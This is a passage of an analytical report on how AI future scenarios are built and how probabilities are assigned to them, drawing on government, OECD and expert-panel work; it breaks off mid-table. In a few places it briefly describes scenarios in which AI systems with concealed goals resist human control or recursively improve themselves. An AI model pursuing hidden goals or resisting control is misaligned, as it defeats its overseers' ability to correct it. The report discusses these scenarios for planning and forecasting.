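The cut from 25 parameters to nine removed "discontinuous take-off", in which a developer goes from automating half of AI research to artificial superintelligence in less than a month. The Centre classed it as an upstream cause that mostly raises the chance of AI systems pursuing the wrong goals. One of the final five scenarios is a takeoff, but none of the nine parameters separates a takeoff lasting a month from one lasting two years, and a government would have very different options in the two cases.

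The Centre for Future Generations considered assigning likelihoods to the scenarios in *The future of AI* but decided against it, preferring to focus readers on each possibility and the decisions that lead to it. It chose the scenarios partly because they were diverse and thought-provoking.

The British Government Office for Science used a similar method in 2023. It took five uncertainties with two extreme outcomes each, which gave 32 combinations, and cut these to 13 by testing the outcomes against one another. Experts then voted for the five they found most diverse and informative, which became the scenarios in the *AI 2030 Scenarios Report*. The office's *AI Scenarios 2030* updated the set in June 2026. It separated job losses from AI adoption, which made six uncertainties, and scored each scenario from 1 to 5 on all of them.

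The new set has five scenarios in three groups, which the Office calls trajectories:

| AI in 2030 | Scenario | What sets it apart |
|---|---|---|
| Outperforms people at a minority of cognitive tasks | Slow Burn | Limited adoption, and security measures contain most harms |
| | Open Frontier | Many companies and countries compete, and malicious use is widespread |
| Matches most people at most cognitive tasks | Augmented Growth | People still supervise most tasks, and many new jobs appear |
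| | Transformation Economy | AI displaces much cognitive work, and profits largely go abroad |
| Outperforms experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | Take-Off | AI systems with concealed goals resist human control |

The trajectories are mutually exclusive if read as levels of capability in 2030, but the five scenarios can overlap. The Government Office for Science expects the real future to mix elements of all five, or to begin as one and turn into another, and it treated their likelihoods as outside the scope of its work.

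The set also gives ministers no scenario for planning around AI that is far above human level and well behaved. In the only scenario with AI that capable, people are losing control of it. The scenarios also generally assume that more capable AI will be used more, though the Office acknowledges that laws, habits and limited access could keep adoption low even if capability is high. None of the five scenarios describes that case, in which a sudden advance in a laboratory would have little immediate effect on the economy.

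### Trajectories defined by pace

A third method is to start from a trend and vary its pace. *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026), a working paper for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), describes four trajectories. It scores each on nine human abilities, including language, creativity and physical manipulation, with 5 as the human level. It rates the best systems of late 2024 at 2 or 3 on all nine. In "Progress Stalls" the scores stay there, and in "Progress Accelerates" seven of them reach 5 by 2030.

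They also extended METR's 50 percent time horizon. They started from GPT-5's 137 minutes on software tasks and a doubling time of seven months, and changed only the pace:

| Trajectory | Assumption | Software time horizon in mid-2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Progress Stalls | One more doubling, then a plateau | 4 hours |
| Progress Slows | Each doubling takes 30% longer | 2 days |
| Progress Continues | The doubling time stays the same | 24 days |
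| Progress Accelerates | Each doubling happens 10% faster | More than a month |

The days in this table appear to be 24 hours long. Doubling 137 minutes eight times gives about 585 hours, which is 24 days around the clock but 73 working days of eight hours. The paper's description of "Progress Continues" includes jobs that would take a person about a month, so the AI in the calculation is more capable than the AI in the description.

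In the last row, the first doubling takes seven months and each later one takes 10 percent less time than the one before, so an infinite number of doublings would take only 7 ÷ 0.1 = 70 months. Like the curve for the size of British warships, this curve goes to infinity at a finite date. By mid-2030 it would have passed through about fifteen doublings, reaching tasks that take a person decades. A small, steady change in pace can therefore separate two trajectories by far more than the table suggests, and nobody could confidently detect a 10 percent difference from the first one or two doublings.

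Scenarios with fixed end points also go out of date quickly. Hobbs and colleagues used evidence up to October 2025 and published in February 2026. By that month, according to METR figures cited by the Government Office for Science, the leading time horizon was about 12 hours, three times the 2030 limit in "Progress Stalls", the lowest trajectory in the paper. METR's estimates have wide margins of error and cover mostly software, so AI could still have stalled at other kinds of work. But as a forecast for software tasks, "Progress Stalls" was probably out of date when it was published. The British scenarios avoid this problem by setting the bottom of their capability scale well above the systems of 2026.

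Hobbs and colleagues say their four trajectories don't cover every plausible course. For example, AI might advance rapidly until 2027 and then stop. The four also assume that different abilities keep improving at roughly their present relative rates, so they add eight variants in which this doesn't hold. In one, AI becomes much better at reasoning while its memory lags behind. In another, it excels at digital work but remains clumsy with physical objects.

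The trajectories can also obscure sudden shifts. AI could improve steadily to a 585-hour horizon in 2030, or it could stagnate until 2029 and then jump to the same level. A reader who classified futures by their 2030 capability would put both in "Progress Continues", although only the second would surprise people. The British scenarios handle this somewhat better by giving dates for changes of pace. In "Slow Burn", progress slows after 2028, and the Office warns that a slowdown could leave institutions unprepared for a later breakthrough.

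Hobbs and colleagues gave no probabilities because they considered the future of AI too uncertain, but their paper contains some evidence about likelihood. The nine experts they interviewed had expectations for 2030 that fitted "Progress Slows" and "Progress Continues", although some also thought faster progress or a plateau plausible. A policymaker who sees only four trajectories labelled "plausible" will miss that the experts leaned towards these two.

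### Why many scenario builders refuse to give numbers

Thus, none of the four sets assigns probabilities to its scenarios. This follows the tradition of Shell, whose planners wanted managers to take several futures seriously. In *The Art of the Long View* (1991), Peter Schwartz, who led scenario planning at Shell in the 1980s, advised against assigning probabilities because managers would be tempted to consider only the most likely scenario.

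Probabilities can tempt people to treat one scenario as the forecast, but leaving them out doesn't remove the temptation. Schwartz warned against sets of three scenarios because people tend to treat the middle one as the forecast, even without probabilities. Probabilities can also keep people from neglecting an unwelcome scenario. A manager who would dismiss "Take-Off" as science fiction may find a 15 percent chance of it harder to ignore. Shell's argument for omitting probabilities is strongest at the start of a planning exercise, when the aim is to get people to imagine unfamiliar worlds at all.

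A deeper objection to giving scenarios probabilities came from climate science. In 2000 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that assesses climate research, published 40 scenarios of future greenhouse-gas emissions without probabilities. The climate scientist Stephen Schneider complained in *Nature* in 2001 that policymakers needed to know how likely the scenarios were. Arnulf Grübler and Nebojsa Nakicenovic, who had worked on the scenarios, replied in the same journal that probabilities in the natural sciences describe things researchers can measure repeatedly, whereas future emissions depend on choices people have yet to make. They feared that experts' subjective probabilities would only disguise the uncertainty.

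Forecasters routinely estimate the probability of events that depend on human choice, such as a candidate winning an election or two countries signing a treaty. The objection that human choice rules out probabilities is much stronger when the people reading the forecast are also the ones making the choice. It would be odd for a government to treat its own future AI policy as a matter of chance, but it can ask for conditional forecasts that each assume a particular policy. The British scenarios already assume that the British government doesn't intervene, so it would make sense to give "Take-Off" a probability on that assumption.

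Grübler and Nakicenovic's other worry, about false precision, applies strongly to AI, because there is no record of similar transitions from which to calculate whether rapid progress has a 15 or a 25 percent chance. But forecasters can acknowledge this by giving a range. The invented ministry's forecasters put 15 percent on rapid progress and arrived at an 18 percent chance of large job losses in call centres. If they instead gave rapid progress a range of 5 to 30 percent, and divided the rest between the other two scenarios in the same proportions as before, the chance of large job losses would be between about 13 and 25 percent. If the ministry would start a retraining programme at anything above 10 percent, it could decide now. If its threshold were 20 percent, it would be worth investigating the probability of rapid progress further.

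### RAND's advice

In their review for RAND, Sarma and colleagues advise planners to use forecasts of artificial general intelligence to structure scenarios and to spend less effort debating precise probabilities. They recommend concentrating on scenarios that are plausible, would have serious consequences and require preparation. Defence planners already plan for a conflict over Taiwan or an attack like that of 11 September 2001 without first agreeing on how likely either is.

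This is good advice when preparation is cheap compared with the harm it would prevent. Suppose a plan costs £10 million and would avert a loss of £2 billion if a certain scenario occurred. On average, the plan is worth buying if the scenario has more than a 0.5 percent chance, so planners don't need to settle whether the chance is 2 or 20 percent. If the plan costs £200 million, the threshold rises to 10 percent, and they do need to settle it. Governments also have limited budgets and must choose which contingencies to prepare for. Even limiting the list to "plausible" scenarios requires a rough judgement of which ones are too unlikely to include. A planner can look for a policy that does tolerably well in every scenario, an approach known as robust decision making, but the result still depends on which scenarios are on the list.

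In RAND's review, Sarma and colleagues don't reject probabilities altogether, and they think some inputs to AI forecasts, such as trends in computing power, have predictive value. But they argue that officials who are given only a 20 percent chance of an event learn little about whether a particular decision would change that chance. They therefore recommend conditional questions, such as how AI's course would differ under another investment or diplomatic strategy. They also want planners to choose in advance the observations that would make them reconsider, such as AI systems completing software projects that last several weeks.

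The Metaculus workshop shows what conditional questions can offer. Its participants considered AI agents built on language models, which might recursively improve the software around those models. They put the chance of this at 90 percent without restrictions on the models' access to their own programming interfaces, and at 67 percent with them. They thought there was only a 7 percent chance of such restrictions by 2027. The unconditional forecast is then

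0.93 × 90% + 0.07 × 67% ≈ 88%.

This figure alone would suggest that self-improvement was almost inevitable. The conditional forecasts suggest that a policy might make a noticeable difference and that nobody expected governments to adopt it. They don't prove that the policy would lower the risk by 23 percentage points, because governments that adopted such restrictions would probably be more cautious in other ways too, which might explain some of the difference. To estimate the effect of the policy itself, a forecaster has to consider what would happen if it were imposed on an otherwise unchanged world.

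### What users do without probabilities

Schneider's main argument was that people who receive scenarios without probabilities will invent their own. Tom Wigley and Sarah Raper soon did so. In a 2001 paper in *Science*, they calculated a probability range for global warming by treating 35 of the panel's emission scenarios as equally likely, although the people who wrote the scenarios had not said they were.

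Giving every scenario equal weight isn't neutral, because each scenario's probability then depends on how many scenarios the authors wrote. "Take-Off" gets 20 percent as one of the five British scenarios, while the same future gets 33 percent as one of the three trajectories. The most extreme of the OECD's four trajectories would get 25 percent. None of these numbers is based on evidence about AI. In the survey by Karger and colleagues, economists who were asked directly gave the rapid scenario 14 percent, though its description differs somewhat from the other two.

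Users can also settle on a single scenario. Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters argued in *Nature* in 2020 that many climate studies had presented a high-emission scenario called RCP8.5 as "business as usual", even though it was an increasingly unlikely worst case. Researchers had developed the scenario without assigning it a probability, but the "business as usual" label misleadingly implied that it was likely.

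Even if Schneider is right, scenario builders' probabilities may be no better than their readers'. The builders may be experts in AI policy with no record of accurate forecasting. But they have usually spent months on the subject and consulted people who know more about parts of it than most readers do. If they publish their probabilities and reasons, readers who disagree can substitute their own numbers, which is much harder to do with an unstated assumption. The case for probabilities is strongest when readers will use the scenarios to predict outcomes or divide a budget, and weakest when they only want to test a plan against unfamiliar conditions.

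### Can a detailed story have a probability?

In *Improving the way we think about projecting future emissions of greenhouse gases* (2008), M. Granger Morgan and David Keith made a different criticism of the climate scenarios, arguing that a detailed storyline has almost no chance of coming true as written. If a story contains twenty independent details, each with a 90 percent chance of being right, the whole story has a 12 percent chance of being right. If each detail has an 80 percent chance, the whole story has about a 1 percent chance. In practice the details are often related, so the probability falls less sharply. Adding a detail can never make a story more probable, but psychologists have found in experiments that it can make the story feel more probable.

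AI scenarios are full of specific details. For "The Pause Perdures", the workshop's experts wrote a story in which terrorists use a language model in 2026 to blackmail politicians in five countries, an Interpol taskforce uncovers the plot, and the outcry leads to a treaty that limits the size of AI training runs. Governments could halt AI for many other reasons. A reader who judged the probability of a pause by this story would either put it far too low, because the story is so specific, or too high, because the plot is convincing. AI 2027, a well-known scenario published in 2025, has the same weakness because it tells both of its endings, a "race" and a "slowdown", as detailed courses of events.

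Morgan and Keith's objection rules out putting a probability on a storyline, but not on broader classes of outcomes. They recommended assigning probabilities to ranges of the quantities that matter, and looking for the many different ways a given outcome could come about. A forecaster could do this with the OECD's trajectories by dividing the software time horizon in mid-2030 into three ranges: less than 100 hours, 100 to 1,000 hours, and more than 1,000 hours. Every possible value falls into exactly one range, so the probabilities can add up to 100 percent. "Progress Continues", at 585 hours, would then illustrate the middle range, and the outcome could fall in that range without the scenario's other details coming true.

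However, a range on one measure leaves out much of what makes a scenario useful. "Augmented Growth" and "Transformation Economy" describe similar AI but very different labour markets. A forecaster can keep that distinction by first giving a probability to each level of capability, then estimating how likely large-scale job losses are at that level. The measure also has to remain usable, and METR's test would need much longer tasks before anyone could tell which of the three ranges had occurred.

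Ranges also only partly solve the problem of futures that nobody has imagined, because they can include an unexpected level of capability but not an unexpected kind of consequence. "Augmented Growth", in which AI brings an economic boom and people keep most of their jobs, has themes that were absent from the British set of 2023. A forecaster who had divided 100 percent among the original five stories would have given it no probability. Anyone who puts probabilities on described scenarios should therefore reserve some for "none of these". The British set needed a new kind of future after three years, which suggests that this share should be more than one or two percent.

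## How are scenario probabilities drawn from experts?

Expert elicitation is a structured procedure for obtaining probabilities from people who know a subject. A well-documented example for AI is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute launched in June 2025. About once a month, the institute asks the same people five or six questions. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes how the institute built the panel and what its members forecast in the first three rounds. One headline result, reported as a 23 percent chance of rapid AI progress by 2030, was not a probability.

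### Choosing the panel

The institute wanted the kind of experts policymakers consult. It listed about 4,000 highly cited computer scientists, leading economists, employees of AI companies and researchers at policy organisations, and 280 of them completed at least one survey. It found more experts through recommendations and a magazine's lists of influential people in AI, bringing the total to 339. The institute also recruited 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the American public.

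When only 7 percent of the people on a list take part, they may differ from the rest. Of the experts in the first wave, 28 percent had ties to effective altruism, a movement whose members often worry about advanced AI, compared with 14 percent of those invited. Employees of the leading AI laboratories made up 8 percent of respondents but 18 percent of those invited. When the institute gave more weight to under-represented groups and less to over-represented ones, the results barely changed. But it could not correct for traits it had not recorded, and people with strong views on AI may be more willing to spend 44 minutes (the experts' median time) on a survey.

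Profession made little difference to the forecasts. Murphy and colleagues made 408 comparisons between pairs of professional groups, and about 8 percent showed a statistically significant difference, when chance alone would produce about 5 percent. A person's forecasting record may matter more, at least for sudden change. In a survey that METR (2025) reported, the median expert gave a 20 percent chance, and the median superforecaster an 8 percent chance, that the growth of effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) would become three times as fast by 2029.

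### Wording the scenarios and deciding who was right

LEAP's three scenarios describe what AI can do by the end of 2030. In the slow scenario, AI can write a literature review as well as a capable doctoral student and plan a family holiday, and household robots can load a dishwasher in some homes with occasional help. In the rapid scenario, AI writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, outcompetes any human software engineer, develops new cures for cancer and does years of research in days or weeks. The moderate scenario lies between them. The question, including all three descriptions, is three and a half pages long.

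A survey also needs a resolution rule, which determines how the organisers will later decide what happened. They can use official statistics to find how many people have jobs in 2030, but not to decide which of three long descriptions fits that year best. The institute therefore chose to have the panel vote at the end of 2030, when each panellist will pick the scenario that best matches the general level of AI progress. In 2025, it asked the panellists to predict what percentage of them would choose each scenario.

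With a rule in place, the institute could reward accuracy. Experts receive about $167 per survey whatever they answer, and they can also win prizes based on a proper scoring rule, which gives forecasters their best average score when they report what they believe. Murphy and colleagues cite earlier work in which such rewards made forecasts more accurate. A prize that depends on a vote five years away is probably a weaker incentive.

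### Reasons and consistency

Panellists also explain their forecasts in writing, which can reveal what they disagree about. For example, two LEAP experts disagreed about how far AI had come in the few years since ChatGPT's release, which their probabilities alone would not show. One saw nothing in that period to justify expecting rapid progress in the next five years, while the other thought progress had been immense and that highly autonomous systems could follow.

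Before combining the answers, the organisers should check that each person's numbers are consistent. Scenario probabilities must add up to 100 percent, and an event can't be less likely to happen by 2040 than by 2030. Conditional forecasts allow a stricter check. Suppose a forecaster gives rapid progress a 20 percent chance and thinks it would bring a 50 percent chance of mass unemployment. Her unconditional forecast of mass unemployment must then be at least 10 percent. If she has put it at 5 percent, the organisers should show her all three numbers and ask which one she wants to change. Adjusting the numbers automatically would make them consistent, but she might not believe the result.

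### Three forecasters, several answers

Once the answers are in, the organisers have to combine them. Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe give these probabilities:

| | Slow | Moderate | Rapid | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 60% | 39% | 1% | 100% |
| Ben | 30% | 66% | 4% | 100% |
| Chloe | 20% | 40% | 40% | 100% |
| Mean | 36.7% | 48.3% | 15.0% | 100% |
| Median | 30% | 40% | 4% | 74% |
| Pooled odds | 35.2% | 48.4% | 6.1% | 89.7% |

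Rapid progress has a 15 percent chance by the mean and a 4 percent chance by the median. Pooling the odds gives a number in between. This method turns each probability into odds by dividing it by the chance that the event doesn't happen. It then takes the geometric mean, which for three numbers is the cube root of their product:

(0.01/0.99 × 0.04/0.96 × 0.40/0.60)^(1/3) ≈ 0.065.

Odds of 0.065 correspond to a probability of 6.1 percent. Murphy and colleagues reported means for the scenarios because only the means are certain to add up to 100 percent. They reported medians for most other questions. The medians and pooled odds would have to be rescaled to add up to 100 percent, which here would raise the median for rapid progress from 4 to 5.4 percent.

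The best method depends on why Chloe disagrees with the others. If she works in an AI laboratory and has seen unpublished results, using the median discards the panel's most useful information. If she misread the question, her mistake determines most of the mean. The mean also barely changes when a doubter becomes more confident. If Ana lowered her forecast for rapid progress from 1 percent to one in a million, the mean would fall only from 15.0 to 14.7 percent. Pooled odds are too sensitive to such changes, and the same revision would cut their result from 6.1 to 0.3 percent.

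Some forecasting tournaments also push the combined forecast away from 50 percent, on the theory that people who each hold part of the evidence would be more confident if they shared it. Raising the pooled odds to the power of 1.5 would lower the probability of rapid progress from 6.1 to 1.6 percent. This adjustment is hard to justify for a panel of AI specialists who have mostly read the same papers.

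Another option is to give more weight to people who have been accurate before. Himmelstein, Atanasov and Budescu studied two seasons of a geopolitical forecasting tournament in *Forecasting forecaster accuracy*, part of a growing body of research in which accurate forecasters tend to stay accurate. If Ana had the best record and got 50 percent of the weight, Ben 30 percent and Chloe 20 percent, the weighted mean probability of rapid progress would be 9.7 percent. If Ana's and Chloe's weights were swapped, it would be 21.4 percent.

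Such a record requires many resolved questions, and AI scenarios resolve slowly. Atanasov and Himmelstein (2023) review other ways to find skilled forecasters, including measures that compare a person's forecasts with other people's. Such a measure would probably give Chloe a low score, even if she were the only one who foresaw a sudden shift. Past accuracy has a similar flaw if the record comes from a period of steady progress, when a person who always extended the trend would have done well.

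In LEAP, the choice between mean and median made little difference. Experts gave the rapid scenario a mean probability of 23 percent and a median of 20 percent, with the middle half of answers between 10 and 30 percent. The choice matters much more when most people put a scenario near zero and a few give it a substantial probability.

### What the 23 percent meant

The experts' average answers were 28 percent for the slow scenario, 49 percent for the moderate one and 23 percent for the rapid one. The public's average for the rapid scenario was 26 percent. Murphy and colleagues originally described the experts' averages as the chances that experts gave each scenario. Gizmodo, for one, then reported how likely the experts thought the technology leaders' rapid timeline was.

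In *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, Yarrow Bouchard (2025) made three objections. One was that the survey's report had left out the words "best matching", although a scenario can be the closest match without coming true as described. One of the report's authors agreed and promised to add the qualification.

Bouchard also thought the slow scenario was far too ambitious to be the lowest option. Metaculus forecasters didn't expect a reliable household robot until mid-2032, and Bouchard put the chance of AI having the slow scenario's capabilities by the end of 2030 below one in a thousand. Respondents might have raised their expectations because the survey presented so much progress as slow. The report's author replied that the wording "best matching" already covered slower worlds and that extra scenarios would have made the survey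 more tiring. Some people had even complained that AI had already achieved the slow scenario.

Bouchard's estimate looks too low for software. In the slow scenario, AI can handle about half of freelance software jobs that take a person eight hours. By early 2026, METR's 50 percent time horizon for the leading systems had passed eight hours, though METR's tasks are tidier than most paid work. The objection is stronger for household robots. Either way, if some readers thought the slow scenario was far-fetched and others thought it had already happened, the same answer could have meant very different things.

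The third objection was the most serious. LEAP had asked for a share of votes, which is not a probability. Bouchard compared this to an election forecast, where expecting a candidate to win 55 percent of the vote doesn't mean giving them a 55 percent chance of winning.

The blogger titotal worked through the consequences. If p is the probability of rapid progress, a is the share of the panel that would choose "rapid" if progress were rapid, and b is the share that would choose it anyway if it were not, then

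expected share = p × a + (1 − p) × b.

A panellist might put 23 percent on rapid progress, and expect 85 percent of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 20 percent to choose it if it doesn't. On average, she then expects 35 percent of the panel to choose "rapid". That is also her best answer under LEAP's scoring, which penalises squared error. The expected share equals her probability of rapid progress only in special cases, such as when the panel always votes unanimously and correctly.

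The formula can also recover a panellist's own probability from her answer. If a panellist with the same view of her colleagues answered 23 percent, her own probability of rapid progress would be only about 5 percent. But many respondents probably never made this calculation and just reported how likely they thought rapid progress was. David Mathers, a superforecaster on the panel, admitted doing so. The published 23 percent is therefore probably an average of answers to at least two different questions, in unknown proportions.

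Ezra Karger, who co-wrote the report, defended asking experts to forecast the panel's vote. The institute can score a forecast of a vote, whereas people may still disagree in 2030 about which scenario occurred. He also trusted the panel's collective judgement more than any one expert's. If a stubborn panellist called Bob will say "rapid" whatever happens, he can still give a useful forecast of what his peers will say. But as titotal replied, a single answer can't separate Bob's views on AI from his views on the panel.

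The institute corrected the report, which now says the average expert expects 23 percent of LEAP panellists to choose the rapid scenario. Karger maintained that the error didn't greatly affect the report's main findings, and titotal agreed that it didn't invalidate the rest of the report, since it concerned one question out of 18. The correction is accurate, but the report still doesn't give planners a probability of rapid progress. In a future survey, the institute could ask panellists for their own probabilities as well as a forecast of the panel's verdict, as titotal suggested. The forecast of the verdict could be scored, and the gap between the two answers would show how much people trusted the panel.

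### Later waves

In the eighth wave, in April and May 2026, the institute again relied on the panel's verdict but this time asked for a probability. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median expert saw an 80 percent chance that more than half of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. AGI was defined as AI that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 percent of the tasks. Assuming that the panel would agree before 2100, the median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. Because the dates depend on that assumption, the experts' medians imply a 40 percent chance of agreement by 2050 (80 percent times 50 percent), not an even chance.

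The same wave repeated an earlier question about how AI's impact by 2040 will compare with that of past technologies. The scale puts electricity at level 8 and agriculture at level 9. Among people who answered both times, nine months apart, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, so the rise did not come from new members joining the panel.

For the ninth wave, in May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked for forecasts that assumed slow or rapid progress by 2030. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports that the median expert put the chance of AI causing a catastrophe by 2100 that kills more than a tenth of humanity at 2 percent after slow progress and 10 percent after rapid progress. To calculate the overall risk, a planner has to weight these figures by the probability of each scenario, so it matters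 whether the 23 percent is the true probability of rapid progress. If it is, that scenario contributes 2.3 percentage points to the total risk, compared with only half a point if the true probability is 5 percent.

### Why described scenarios can seem too likely

Even with an unambiguous question, the way people judge probabilities can distort the answers. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman reported one such error, the conjunction fallacy, in 1983 after surveying 115 participants at a forecasting conference, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations the following year. Another estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the suspension would follow. An invasion and a suspension together can't be more likely than a suspension alone. Yet the typical estimate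 (a geometric mean) was 0.47 percent for both together and 0.14 percent for the suspension alone. The invasion gave people a reason for the suspension, which made the suspension easier to imagine.

A scenario writer who explains that rapid progress will come from AI systems taking over AI research may lead experts to make the same error. Tversky and Kahneman also tested a remedy. When they asked what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were both over 55 and had had a heart attack, 65 percent of respondents gave the second group a higher figure. When they asked how many of 100 men fell into each group, only 25 percent made the mistake. It is less clear that asking for counts would help with forecasts of AI in 2030, because there is no comparable group to picture.

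People may also assign a higher probability to an event when it is split into parts. Tversky and Derek Koehler asked Stanford students in 1994 about the causes of death in the United States. Students who judged natural causes as a whole put them at 58 percent of deaths on average. Those who judged heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately gave figures that added up to 73 percent. If a survey on AI listed three routes to rapid progress but only one description of slow progress, respondents would probably overestimate the total probability of rapid progress. The organisers can reduce this problem by describing every scenario in equal detail. They can also ask for the probabilities of both the whole and its parts, and have respondents reconcile any difference.

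A list of options also pulls people towards equal shares. Craig Fox and Robert Clemen showed in 2005 that the probabilities people assign depend on how the questioner divides up the possibilities. They proposed that people start by giving each option the same probability and then don't adjust enough. As a rough model with n options,

stated probability = (1 − w) × real belief + w ÷ n,

where w is the strength of the pull. Suppose w is one half and an expert really believes that rapid progress has a 10 percent chance. Asked to choose between "rapid" and "not rapid", she would say 30 percent. With three scenarios she would say about 22 percent, and with five, 15 percent. Fox and Clemen found that the pull was weaker among people who knew more about the subject, but leading experts in decision analysis still showed it. LEAP's 49 percent for the moderate scenario shows that respondents did more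 than divide 100 by three, but the pull may still have raised the figure for rapid progress.

Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who later helped found the Forecasting Research Institute, asked specialists to work through detailed scenarios for the future of Japan and of Canada, including the possible secession of Quebec. *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) reports that as the specialists imagined more ways each future could unfold, they raised the probability of each, and their totals came to well over 100 percent. Forecasters who drew on many ideas were usually more accurate than others, but they were especially prone to this. A survey like LEAP, which makes the answers add up to 100 percent, would hide the excess without removing the distortion, because respondents would have to take probability away from some scenarios to make room for the ones they had imagined most vividly.

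Training has improved forecasts in other settings. In the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament that Tetlock co-led, forecasters who took a roughly one-hour course in probabilistic reasoning were 6 to 11 percent more accurate than untrained ones over four years. The course included advice on base rates and averaging several estimates. But most of the tournament's questions resolved within about a year and had closer historical precedents than rapid AI progress does.

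All of these effects tend to inflate the probability people give to a vivid scenario they would otherwise consider unlikely. But the 23 percent forecast may not be too high, because experts may also start from views that are too conservative. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that experts underestimated progress on a coding benchmark. If so, correcting only for the psychological effects could make their forecasts worse.

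### How wording changes dates

The clearest evidence that wording affects forecasts comes from AI Impacts' repeated surveys of AI researchers. In the 2023 survey, Grace, Sandkühler, Stewart and their colleagues asked some respondents when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and asked others the same question about every occupation. The combined forecast for a 50 percent chance was 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations, even though an occupation seems to be a collection of tasks.

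The questions differed in more than their wording. Only respondents to the question about tasks were told to assume that science would continue without major disruption, while the others first considered several particular occupations. Some people may also have associated occupations more strongly with physical work. Whatever the cause, the 69-year gap was much larger than the effect of a year of new evidence. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, which spanned the release of ChatGPT, the date for tasks became 13 years earlier.

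In another experiment, AI Impacts changed only the form of the answer. Researchers who named the year by which an event would have a 50 percent chance of happening tended to expect it sooner than those who gave its probability by fixed years. Wording also affected judgements of risk. Depending on the version of the question, between 38 and 51 percent of respondents saw at least a 10 percent chance that advanced AI would lead to outcomes as bad as human extinction.

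The answer format can change estimates of rare events enormously. Bouchard cites a 2023 survey by the Forecasting Research Institute in which the median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5 percent when people answered in percentages. When they answered in the form "1 in X" and were given examples such as the odds of being struck by lightning, the median was 1 in 15 million. If a survey offers only whole percentages, researchers can't tell whether someone who answers 1 percent means one in a hundred or one in a million.

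Organisers can measure such effects by giving randomly chosen groups different versions of the same question. The institute says it is testing framing effects within LEAP. For its scenario question, it could show half of the panel the original slow scenario and the other half one in which AI barely improves after 2025. If the probability of rapid progress was 20 percent with the original and 10 percent with the new version, a planner should use the whole range, because neither version is clearly the neutral one.

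## How do models turn assumptions into scenario probabilities?

A forecaster who builds a model has to write down the assumptions behind a probability, which survey respondents rarely do. The forecaster then usually works out what those assumptions imply with a Monte Carlo simulation. The forecaster gives each uncertain input a probability distribution. A computer draws one value at random from each distribution, runs the model with those values, and repeats this thousands of times. The probability of a scenario is the share of runs that end in it.

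### Counting runs

A forecaster can do a very small simulation by hand. Suppose the leading AI systems have a time horizon of 16 hours, and she wants to know when AI will be able to do all the coding at an AI company. She thinks this might take four more doublings of the time horizon (to about six working weeks), seven (to about a working year) or ten (to about eight working years). A doubling might take 4, 7 or 12 months. If all the values are equally likely and the two inputs are independent, there are nine equally likely runs, with these waiting times in months:

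| | 4 doublings | 7 doublings | 10 doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months each | 16 | 28 | 40 |
| 7 months each | 28 | 49 | 70 |
| 12 months each | 48 | 84 | 120 |

Three of the nine runs take less than three years, so a "fast" scenario with that limit gets a probability of 33 percent. Four runs take between three and six years (44 percent), and two take longer (22 percent).

These probabilities also depend on how the inputs are related. If slow doublings always went with a demanding target, only the runs of 16, 49 and 120 months would remain. The probability of the slowest scenario would then rise from 22 to 33 percent, even though the forecaster's view of each input had not changed.

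Realistic models have too many combinations of parameter values to list in a table. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, has a model with 33 parameters, according to METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026). With only three values for each parameter, there would be more than five quadrillion combinations. Forecasters instead sample combinations at random, drawing likely values more often than unlikely ones.

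### Models based on computing power

The oldest models compare computers with the brain. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec estimated how many operations a brain performs per second and predicted human-level AI by 2010, when he expected supercomputers to reach that speed. In 1999 he moved the date to 2040.

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, turned the comparison into a probabilistic forecast. She asked how much computation it would take to train an AI system that would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She considered six hypotheses, with the lowest estimate based on the computation a human brain performs between birth and adulthood and the highest on the computation of all nervous systems over the course of evolution. She gave the lowest a probability of 5 percent and the highest 10 percent, and put most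 of the probability on the four in between. She reserved another 10 percent for the possibility that none of the six was right.

For each hypothesis, Cotra projected when somebody could afford that much computation, allowing for better algorithms that would reduce the amount needed. She then combined the hypotheses using the sum from the invented ministry's call-centre example, with her weights in place of the scenario probabilities.

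Her median date was 2050. She chose the weights using her own judgement, so the simulation could show what her opinions implied without showing that they were correct.

Cotra's model did not account for AI speeding up AI research. Tom Davidson, also at Open Philanthropy, added this effect in 2023. He divided research on AI software and hardware into many tasks and estimated how much additional effective compute an AI system would need to go from automating a fifth of them to automating all of them. As AI takes over some tasks, research speeds up, so AI can automate the remaining tasks sooner. If the compute gap is small, the transition can be abrupt even though computing power grows smoothly.

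With Davidson's own settings, the model put AGI in 2040. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) reports that computing power and algorithms then improved faster than he had expected, and that entering the newer figures into the same equations brings the date forward to the late 2020s or early 2030s.

### When a feedback loop speeds up

Whether such a loop produces a sudden shift depends on two opposing forces. Better AI increases research output, but each discovery tends to make the next one harder to find. In a simple form,

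growth rate of A = k × A^(f − d),

where A is the efficiency of AI software, k sets the initial pace, f measures how strongly better AI raises research output, and d measures how quickly new improvements become harder to find. When A doubles, research output is multiplied by 2^f and the effort needed for each further percentage gain is multiplied by 2^d. If f is larger than d, growth keeps speeding up. If f is smaller, growth fades, and if they are equal, A doubles at regular intervals.

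Suppose d is 1 and the first doubling takes a year:

| | f = 1.2 | f = 0.8 |
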